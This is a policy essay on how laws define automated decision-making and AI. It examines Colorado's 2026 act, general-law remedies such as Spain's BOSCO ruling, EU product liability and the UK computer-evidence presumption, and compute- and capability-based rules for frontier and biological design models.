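Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to "automated decision-making technology". The term covers technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output", such as a score, a ranking or other information, if someone uses the output to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The technology does not have to learn or infer. Robodebt, which divided a yearly wage by 26, would have met the definition because its software processed a person's wages and officials used the result to decide whether that person owed money.

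Technology that meets the definition creates legal duties only if it "materially influences" a "consequential decision". Such a decision must concern someone's access to, eligibility for or terms in one of seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits.

To materially influence a decision, an output must be more than a negligible factor in it and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the choices. If a program scores ten applicants for a flat and the landlord interviews only the top three, the score materially influences the decision. It does not if the landlord looks at the score only after choosing a tenant.

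| Text | Technology covered | Kind of decision that triggers duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Any technology that assists or replaces officials' judgment | Federal decisions affecting rights, privileges or interests | In force |
| Senate Algorithmic Accountability bill | Any computation that serves as a basis for a decision | "Critical" decisions by large companies | In committee |
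| Colorado, 2024 act | AI systems that infer | "Consequential" decisions | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Any computation on personal data, apart from listed exclusions | "Consequential" decisions in seven domains | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

The replacement statute's definition covers a wider range of techniques than the 2024 act's, but its duties are lighter. It removed the risk management programmes and annual impact assessments that the 2024 act required, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new statute narrower in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), which is accurate for the burden on companies but not for the definition.

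A business that uses covered technology must tell people so in advance, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human review the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give their customers information on intended uses, training data and known limitations. Developers and the businesses that use their technology must keep records for at least three years.

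The act does not require anyone to test whether the software works. A developer in Fujitsu's position, with staff who knew of Horizon's faults before its roll-out, would have to disclose them to its customer. But a developer that had never looked for faults would have nothing to disclose. The right to correct data does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores", which would matter in a case like Robodebt. A woman whose averaged income was wrong would call the figure inaccurate data about her, but the agency could reply that it was an estimate.

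Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points to new accommodations for health care, insurance, credit, education and medical devices. For example, most health providers and health insurers are exempt from nearly all the duties except when they make employment decisions. Lenders can rely on the notices that federal law already requires if they also satisfy the act.

### Calculators, databases and spreadsheets

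The Colorado act excludes fourteen technologies by name. Most of them, such as firewalls, web hosting and spell-checking, are rarely used to make decisions about people, but calculators, databases and spreadsheets are used that way more often.

The exclusion for spreadsheets applies only if they "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning or large language models. Idaho's formula could fall on either side. If staff simply typed in a person's details and applied the resulting budget, the spreadsheet required no analysis and the act would cover it. If a court decided that a clerk's check of the figures amounted to analysis, the act would not cover it. The reference to machine learning also makes coverage depend on technique again. A company whose spreadsheet contains weights from a regression would have to decide whether regression is machine learning, a question that European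 insurers and banks have been disputing.

The exclusions for "calculators" and "databases" have no such conditions. An agency could describe a program that works out benefit entitlements as a calculator. Richardson tests her narrow definition on two systems, one of which is the police gang database, a list of suspected gang members that can lead to harsher charges. Colorado's act would exclude it because it is a database and because policing is not one of the seven domains.

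A bill before the Georgia General Assembly has a better version of this exclusion. It also mentions calculators and spreadsheets, but only as examples of tools that do not help make consequential decisions and do not materially affect people, so software that does both would not be excluded just for being a spreadsheet. However, the bill's main definition still depends on technique, because it refers to machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics and AI. A formula like Idaho's might therefore fall outside the bill if a person had chosen every figure in it.

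### Benefit fraud under the Colorado act

The definition of a consequential decision has its own exclusions, including "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". Of the earlier cases, Michigan's MiDAS is the one this wording is most likely to exclude. On a broad reading, flagging a claim, finding fraud and imposing the penalty are all activities relating to a fraud-prevention technology, so the act would impose no duties in relation to such a system.

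On a narrower reading, the exclusion covers only the detection. Cancelling someone's benefit would still be a decision about eligibility, so the act would cover software that materially influenced it. Another clause supports this reading by exempting businesses from disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programmes. That exemption would be much less necessary if decisions involving fraud software were already outside the act. A court could still take the broad view, since "activities relating to" is very loose wording.

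A profile like DUO's would probably be excluded on either reading, because it only selected students for checks, and officials decided on the grant after a home visit. Robodebt fits the "fraud prevention" exclusion less well, because it searched for overpayments whether or not the recipient had been dishonest. But the right to an explanation and a human review arises only after an "adverse outcome", which the act defines mainly as a decision that denies, ends or reduces access to a service. A demand to repay benefits from two years earlier might count as revoking past eligibility, or it might not count.

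Legislators have a reason to protect fraud detection, since a detailed explanation could help people evade it, but the confidentiality clause already deals with that risk. The further exclusion could leave wrongly accused people without even a notice that software was involved. Canada's guide, by contrast, lists fraud estimation as an example of what its directive covers.

It is also unclear whether the Colorado act applies to public agencies. It places its duties on a "person doing business in Colorado", which does not naturally describe a benefits office. It also treats violations as deceptive trade practices, a category of consumer law for conduct in the course of a business or occupation. But public benefits are one of the act's seven domains, and the text expressly includes decisions on eligibility and renewal. A clause on education also refers to a "district complaint or appeal process",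 which suggests that the drafters had public school districts in mind.

If agencies are not covered, the public-benefits domain would still apply to private contractors that decide claims on a state's behalf. A software company that sold a system directly to an agency might not have to provide documentation, because developers owe it only to a "deployer", which must also be a person doing business in the state. The attorney general could settle some of these questions through rules.

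Even if the act covers agencies, the people they harm cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and his department also acts as the state's lawyer. Until the cure provision expires in 2030, he must usually allow 60 days for a violation to be fixed before he sues. Claimants in Michigan and Australia won compensation through their own lawsuits, but claimants in Colorado would have to seek it under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

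### The xAI lawsuit and the start date

The AI company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 to block the state's 2024 AI act, making six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department intervened on 24 April. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department argued that the act would make developers discriminate by protected characteristics and would allow discrimination that promotes diversity. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) notes that the intervention was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025.

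Three days later the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold at the request of xAI and the attorney general, Philip Weiser. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues, within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules under the 2024 act or its replacement. The order also pauses enforcement of the act and, as worded, of replacement legislation passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction.

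The new act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and on consumers' rights by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. In early December 2026 it was unclear whether he would meet that deadline. If he adopted the rules that day, xAI would have until 29 January to file its motion, and the court would then need time to decide. So unless the court changes its order, the act could be in force for weeks or months before anyone can enforce it.

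The challenge may also be weaker now, because much of the equal protection argument was directed at a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, which the replacement law does not contain. The replacement leaves discrimination to Colorado's existing law and divides fault between developers and the businesses that use their software. xAI could still object that the required notices and documentation compel it to speak.

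### Breadth and compliance burden

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, advice to state legislators from a US think tank, warns against a "one size fits all" definition and recommends defining the particular systems of concern. A definition that covers any computation is indeed broad. It would cover a restaurant's sorting of waiters' job applications by years of experience, because that computes a ranking from personal data for an employment decision.

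EPIC's survey of definitions, *What's in a Name*, offers a direct reply, which is that a less complex system is not necessarily less capable of being "harmful or inaccurate". Idaho's spreadsheet and Robodebt support this. A list of particular systems also depends on drafters anticipating which software will go wrong, and few people drafting a law on algorithms before the Horizon scandal would have included bookkeeping software. EPIC's reply justifies a wide definition, but it does not show that the restaurant should have to conduct an impact assessment.

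The texts limit the burden in three ways. The Senate bill would apply mainly to larger firms, and one of its thresholds is average receipts above $50 million, according to the summary site PolicyRisk. Canada scales duties to the severity of the decision. Colorado reduces the duties for everyone. The restaurant would be too small for the Senate bill. In Colorado, unless its spreadsheet was exempt, it would owe applicants a notice, an explanation if it rejected them and perhaps a review.

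Canada's approach seems the best of the three for the harms described earlier. A size threshold would exempt a small company whose software screened thousands of tenants, and Colorado's light duties do not include the testing that could reveal a bad formula. Canada requires testing, but it relies on departments to classify their own systems, and a department that wants to avoid work has an incentive to understate the impact. Too little has been published about any of the three approaches to compare their costs and benefits fairly. Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have driven companies away.

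Vagueness is a more serious difficulty. The decision-based texts avoid disputes over what "infers" means, but they will produce others over what counts as "judgment" or material influence. The relevant facts are easier to find, however. A business knows whether it rejects everyone below a certain score, and a regulator can check by comparing scores with outcomes, without knowing how the model was built. Colorado's attorney general may also adopt presumptions and examples to clarify "materially influence".

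Laws on decisions cannot entirely replace laws on AI. Software that generates sexual deepfakes harms people without deciding anything about them, and Colorado's act also leaves out advertising and content moderation. The act would mostly not have covered Horizon either. Prosecution is not a covered domain, and the employment domain requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, while the postmasters were largely self-employed.

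If the technique does not matter, it is not obvious why a law should cover an income average that a computer calculates but not the same average worked out by a clerk on paper. The best answer is scale. A clerk's mistake affects the cases on one desk, while Robodebt applied the same wrong assumption to hundreds of thousands of people at little extra cost per case. Scale justifies special attention to software that handles many cases, but it is a less persuasive reason to regulate the restaurant, which would reject the same few waiters if it screened them by hand.

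## The case for relying on general law

Some lawyers and regulators think that a gap in the legal definition of AI matters less than it seems to, because older laws already forbid many of the harms that AI statutes leave out, whatever software is involved. A restaurant that turned waiters away because of their race would break the law whether it sorted their applications by hand, in a spreadsheet or with a neural network. In a 2017 speech on pricing software, Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect competitors' confidential prices and then tell them all what to charge, software may not do it either.

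Relying on general law costs a bakery with a harmless forecasting spreadsheet nothing, and no court has to decide what "infers" means. The victims of Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon won their cases without any AI statute, although some compensation came more than ten years after the software went into use. The approach works better in some bodies of law than in others, and four matter most here.

### Administrative law and the BOSCO ruling

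Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Applicants send their details to an electricity supplier, which enters them into BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO returns one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, the applicant does not, or the program could not check. It includes a reason only in the last case, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

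A government decree sets the requirements. The income limit depends on household size and rises in special circumstances such as disability. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income. BOSCO applies these rules and, as far as the judgment describes it, does not learn from data, so the EU's AI Act would very probably not cover it.

The government made existing recipients apply again by the end of 2018. BOSCO approved about 1.5 million, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by the free software campaign group FSFE. These figures do not measure BOSCO's errors, since many eligible households may never have applied. But BOSCO did wrongly reject some applicants, including a retired widow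 who was entitled to the discount even if her income was over the limit.

Civio, a non-profit organisation in Madrid, asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code. In 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Two courts upheld that refusal, in 2021 and 2024. They accepted that copyright protected the code and that attackers could use it to reach tax and social security records. The second court also agreed with the government that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure, and that judges could still review the legality of each decision. This reasoning is close to the general-law view, because it makes the software irrelevant as long as someone can challenge the result.

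The Supreme Court disagreed in September 2025 and ordered the government to hand over the code. It said that people who are given no reasons find it harder to complain, that errors are harder to detect, and that they multiply when a program repeats them. The court accepted that copyright and security were legitimate interests, but said the government had to weigh them against the public's interest in checking the program. It noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. An explanation of how BOSCO was meant to work was not enough, because only the code would show whether its instructions matched the regulations.

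The court's reasoning did not depend on whether BOSCO was AI. The court used a statutory definition of automated administrative action, which covers anything an authority does entirely by electronic means without an employee's direct involvement, and took its definition of "algorithm" from a dictionary. Under this reasoning, a program that only advised officials, as DUO's risk profile did, would still be public information. But the government might have a better chance of keeping that program's code secret, because the court gave weight to the fact that BOSCO made the decision itself.

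The ruling gave Civio a right to the code but did not give the widow her discount. It also took seven years, as Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) points out, though Civio had already reported significant errors in BOSCO in 2019. By August 2026, Civio was preparing new requests to challenge administrations that refused to comply with the precedent, starting with social security and public employment services. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that the Digital Freedom Fund, which finances such litigation, gave Civio €25,000 for this research.

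Other countries need not follow Spain. A 2016 French law treats source code as a government document that authorities must release in certain circumstances, though FSFE notes that French courts have sometimes blocked access. Under a Dutch ruling, the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates stayed secret.

### Discrimination law

Discrimination law can cover software that nobody designed to discriminate. In the United States, it does so mainly through disparate impact, a doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its results. Suppose an employer's points table passes 60 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. The pass rate for Black applicants is half the rate for white applicants, well below the four-fifths ratio used as a warning sign in federal guidelines. The employer then has to show that the table is related to the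 job and necessary for the business. Even then, it may lose if it refused to adopt an equally useful method that excluded fewer people.

The claimant does not have to show who chose the points or whether a model learned them. European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. The Dutch government acknowledged indirect discrimination in DUO's risk profile, and no one had to establish that the profile was AI.

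The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, then set out to close, by the end of September, its pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its regulations applying the doctrine to organisations that receive federal money.

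Congress has not repealed disparate-impact liability in employment law, so workers can still sue. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, saying employers that used its screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

The federal retreat matters more for discrimination by software than for most other kinds. An applicant sees their own rejection, while disparate impact shows up only in the results of many applicants. An agency can demand records of those results from an employer before anyone sues, but a private claimant usually has to sue to get them, and so must already suspect something is wrong.

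A law can also mention algorithms without giving people much to enforce. Article 23 of Spain's 2022 equality law, which the Tribunal Supremo quotes, requires authorities to favour mechanisms that reduce bias in decision-making algorithms "whenever technically feasible". The article covers rule-based programs, but the duty is so vague that someone who had lost a benefit could do little with it.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

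Under EU product liability law, people can claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that its manufacturer was careless. The 1985 rules left unclear whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) counts software as a product, whether people install it on a device or use it over the internet. The recitals mention AI systems alongside ordinary computer programs, and the same rules apply to both. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

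Suppose a commercial app calculates insulin doses with a fixed formula, and a programming error doubles the dose. The app is unlikely to be an AI system under the EU Act, because people wrote the formula. Under the directive, a patient hospitalised as a result could claim medical costs and lost income from the manufacturer. The patient would have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

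The directive covers only certain losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except to the product itself or to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless people use the data for professional purposes |
| Purely financial loss | No |
| Discrimination or breach of privacy | Not by itself |

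The last two rows exclude most of the harm that rule-based software has done in the recorded scandals. A wrongful demand for A$2,275, like the one in the Robodebt example, causes purely financial loss. Someone whose doctor diagnosed depression after such a demand could argue that this was an injury, but they would still have to show that the software lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. That test fits a wrong sum poorly. The directive also applies only to products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, so software that an agency wrote for its own use might not qualify, though a program bought from a contractor probably would.

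The directive is more helpful on evidence. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions.

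The AI Act's definition may still matter, because a court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. Someone injured by a high-risk AI system could perhaps rely on a breach of the AI Act, but someone injured by a rule-based program would have to rely on a breach of some other safety law. Medical device rules would probably cover the insulin app, but not all software has rules of that kind.

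The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the law. Software sold before then stays under the 1985 rules. But if a later update modifies it substantially, the modified version counts as newly supplied, so older programs may gradually come under the new rules.

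### Competition law and rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, and that the software used the data to recommend prices to all of them. The allegations match Ohlhausen's example of Bob almost exactly. The claim rests on the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade, and would be much the same if RealPage's employees had worked out the rents on paper.

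Under a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data to set rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor would check its compliance. These terms mostly restrict the data and leave RealPage free to use almost any technique. Tenants had already reached separate settlements with many of the landlords, worth more than $140 million in total.

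The Sherman Act's weak point is that it requires an agreement. If every hotel buys the same pricing software and independently follows its advice, prices may rise without any unlawful agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, finding that the licences did not themselves restrain competition.

California amended its competition law in October 2025, effective January 2026. Assembly Bill 325 defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology, including a computer, software, or other technology", that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The act forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. It also makes suing easier, because claimants no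 longer have to allege at the outset facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

California's definition would cover a spreadsheet that averages competing landlords' rents if the landlords shared it, but not a landlord's private pricing model, however sophisticated, because only one business uses it. The state's legislators evidently thought the general rule was not enough, which counts against relying on old law alone. But they amended competition law without adding a test for AI, and their definition covers simple software better than most AI statutes do.

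### The presumption that computers work correctly

Courts can apply general law to any software, but their rules of evidence may favour the software's owner. In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) traces this presumption to the repeal of a 1984 rule, which required anyone relying on a computer's records to show that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the records' accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the repeal in 1997, and Parliament enacted it in 1999. The presumption has applied since 2000, the year the Post Office began prosecuting people on evidence from its Horizon software.

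A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. But a postmaster whose screen showed a £1,000 shortfall could see only the screen and the cash, while Fujitsu and the Post Office had the records of faults. As Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues, the evidence a defendant needs is unlikely to be available without access to the system.

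The Ministry of Justice blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, New Law Journal reported. In April 2024, Lord Camrose, a minister in the previous government, made a similar point when he resisted an attempt to remove the presumption. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the postmasters, replied that the presumption had made those failures easier, according to the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024).

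Lord Arbuthnot's reply seems right, since a prosecutor who does not have to prove that the software works has little reason to look for faults. But the old rule might not have protected the postmasters, because a court might have accepted a Post Office witness's assurance that Horizon was working properly.

The government asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. It wanted any change to apply to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, but not to evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The proposal would apply whether or not the software learns, so it would include Horizon, which AI statutes leave out. It would exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates a figure from a measurement much as Horizon calculated a balance from transactions. This is probably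 because courts hear many driving cases, and the government warned in a press release that badly planned changes could delay or derail prosecutions (UK Government, 2025).

Reform of the rules on computer evidence has been slow. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set conditions for admitting such evidence (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). When the House of Lords debated the subject on 10 March, the Labour peer Lord Beamish complained that ministers had put reform in the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

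The EU directive takes nearly the opposite approach. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence about its software, the court presumes that the software was defective. Neither rule depends on a definition of AI, so lawmakers could greatly improve general law for people harmed by simple software just by changing who has to prove what.

### Where general law works and where it fails

General law works best for physical injuries. The patient who took the wrong insulin dose knows about the harm, can identify the manufacturer and has a loss that the directive covers. It also works reasonably well for price-fixing, where each tenant may lose only a little but a public authority can investigate and a class action can combine the losses.

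General law works less well for refusals of benefits. BOSCO's applicants knew that they had been refused, and the courts could order the government to explain itself, but Civio had to spend years on the case. Hidden scoring is even harder to challenge. A job applicant rejected by a points table may never learn that the table existed, and cannot use discrimination law without knowing how other applicants did. Data protection law gives some people a right to information about fully automated decisions, but it does not cover every score that an official or employer looks at. General law works worst in criminal prosecutions, where the defendant may lose their liberty before anyone examines the software.

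Supporters of general law can answer that the threat of a lawsuit also protects people who never sue, since companies test their products to avoid paying damages. This is plausible for the maker of an insulin app, which would have to pay for its own mistakes, but much less convincing for public agencies. Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite the 2014 legal advice. They would not have to pay the compensation themselves, and the people who received the debts had no way of knowing about the advice.

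## The case for special rules only for general-purpose or highly capable models

The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent damage that no company could pay for. A court can make the maker of an insulin app compensate one patient, but a developer whose model had helped someone shut down a country's hospitals or start an epidemic would go bankrupt before most victims received any money. Some people therefore want new rules that apply to the most capable AI models before release, but would leave benefits calculators and bookkeeping software to older laws.

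The argument for special rules depends on the claim that certain severe risks come from general-purpose or highly capable models, and hacking is the best evidence for it so far. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how models that find security flaws very quickly led the White House to prepare to act as a gatekeeper, fifteen months after President Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. Anthropic had withheld one such model, Mythos, from public use because of safety concerns. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by independent experts for a group of governments, noted that several companies had added safeguards to new general-purpose models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A loan scorer can treat people unfairly, but it raises no concern about hacking or biological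 weapons.

Rules that cover only the largest models would also spare most businesses the expense of compliance. The higher estimate in the debate over the EU's AI Act was that complying with its high-risk rules might add up to 17% to the cost of a €200,000 system. A company that spends €100 million training a model could spend €1 million on tests and paperwork and raise its costs by only 1%. A school that ranks applicants in a spreadsheet would have no obligations under such rules. Even some companies that would bear the burden support the idea. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants officials to be able to stop or discourage the release of a frontier model if outside tests show unacceptable risks, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

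### What makes a model general-purpose or frontier

According to the European Parliament, the EU Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be able to form part of many different products. Since "wide" is vague, the European Commission published an indicative test in July 2025. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not qualify, however much computing its training took.

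The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute to this group because of their capabilities. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

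Several US states have set the threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, a bill that Illinois passed in 2026, all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). California's law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks, so it would not cover a very large model that did only one thing.

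California reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, while New York allows 72 hours.

| Rule | Must the model be general? | Threshold | Main consequence |
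|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | No fixed number, but 10^23 operations is an indication | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Testing, incident reports and security |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Above 10^26 operations | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023, since revoked | No | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government |
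| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Classified test of cyber capability | Voluntary early access for the government |

### Counting operations

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can work out before training whether its model will cross one. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 after a million seconds, or about twelve days, and 10^26 after about 116 days. The company's engineers would have to do this planning anyway. By contrast, European insurers and banks have corresponded with regulators for years without settling whether a regression "infers".

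Lawmakers still need to settle some details, such as whether to count the computing used to produce synthetic training data. But few companies are close enough to the threshold for these details to matter. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would have covered far fewer.

The thresholds are weak because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If they needed a third as much each year, roughly the past trend for language models, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2029. The 2029 model would be just as dangerous but fall below both the American and European thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which transfers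 some of the large model's ability using little compute.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept much of this but defend compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They think other evidence should determine what the developer has to do. The EU's system is similar because the Commission can change the threshold and designate models individually. State laws that rely on 10^26 alone will need regular amendment to keep covering the models legislators had in mind.

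### The US order of June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, covers models based on their cyber capabilities instead of a count of operations. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for assessing "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models reach that level after consulting other officials.

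Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

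Testing capability directly avoids the main fault of compute thresholds, because a model that became very good at hacking after modest training would still qualify. The order also does not require generality, so on its wording a narrow model that only finds security flaws could be a covered frontier model. But the order concerns only hacking, so a model with outstanding skill in biology and none in hacking would fall outside it.

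The order gives up most of the certainty that made thresholds attractive. As Latham & Watkins point out, the public may never learn where the line is, and a company may have to ask the government whether its model crosses it. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

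It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Rozenshtein called the department's letter "standardless". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The arrangement affects few firms, as supporters of frontier rules want, but those firms cannot easily predict what the government will ask of them.

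### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from large collections of DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. A laboratory might use one to find a more stable enzyme or a better vaccine component. These models are narrow and tool-like. A scientist types in a request, gets a list of candidates and does the rest of the work.

The thresholds now in force probably don't cover biological design models. ESM3, a protein model released by EvolutionaryScale in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. It would also be too specialized to count as general-purpose. In the EU, software built on such a model would be an AI system because it infers its outputs from what it has learned, but biological design is not on the Act's high-risk list, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific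 research. The gap in the EU is therefore in the duties the Act imposes, while the state frontier laws exclude such models by definition.

Assessments of the risk have changed quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing AI tools could help design fairly simple things, such as single molecules, but could not design a new virus, partly because suitable training data did not exist. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are not a threat to people, but the result cast doubt on the Academies' conclusion about virus design.

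Also in September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published a risk index of biological AI tools. They rated 57 leading tools and put just under a quarter in the group of greatest concern. Most of that group were fully open, so anyone could download them. The International AI Safety Report repeated these findings in 2026 and added that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

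These ratings are based largely on experts' judgement of the potential for misuse, not on records of attacks. Someone with a design would still need a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, so the specialised tools mostly extend what trained biologists can do. A general-purpose chatbot raises a different worry because it can explain things to people who lack that training. This difference supports putting the strictest rules on general models, but it doesn't justify ignoring specialised ones.

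Unusually, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 covered narrow models of this kind. It required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The imaginary company with 10,000 chips would pass 10^23 in under three hours. ESM3 would have been above the biological threshold and far below the general one.

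The number is probably lower because a general model spends most of its training on other subjects, such as French grammar and film reviews, so it needs far more computing to reach a given level of skill in biology. The other compute thresholds are based on the idea that larger and more general models are more worrying, while this one also depended on what the model had learned from. It was still crude, since a model of plant proteins could be over the threshold and a riskier but smaller model under it. But developers of models over the threshold only had to report on them, including the results of safety tests, so the rule put little burden on the developer of a harmless model.

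President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 and called its reporting requirement one of his predecessor's "radical practices" (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The June 2026 order tests for cyber capability but did not restore a biological threshold.

### The EU ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes

Software that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude needs much less computing than any frontier model. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model from 2022, reported about 150,000 chip-hours of training, on chips that can each perform at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. That comes to no more than 2 × 10^23 operations, around a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Using the finished software is even easier. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* ("How the EU wants to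 curb sexualised deepfakes"; Köver, 2026) describes a service that asks only for an email address and gives away the first few images.

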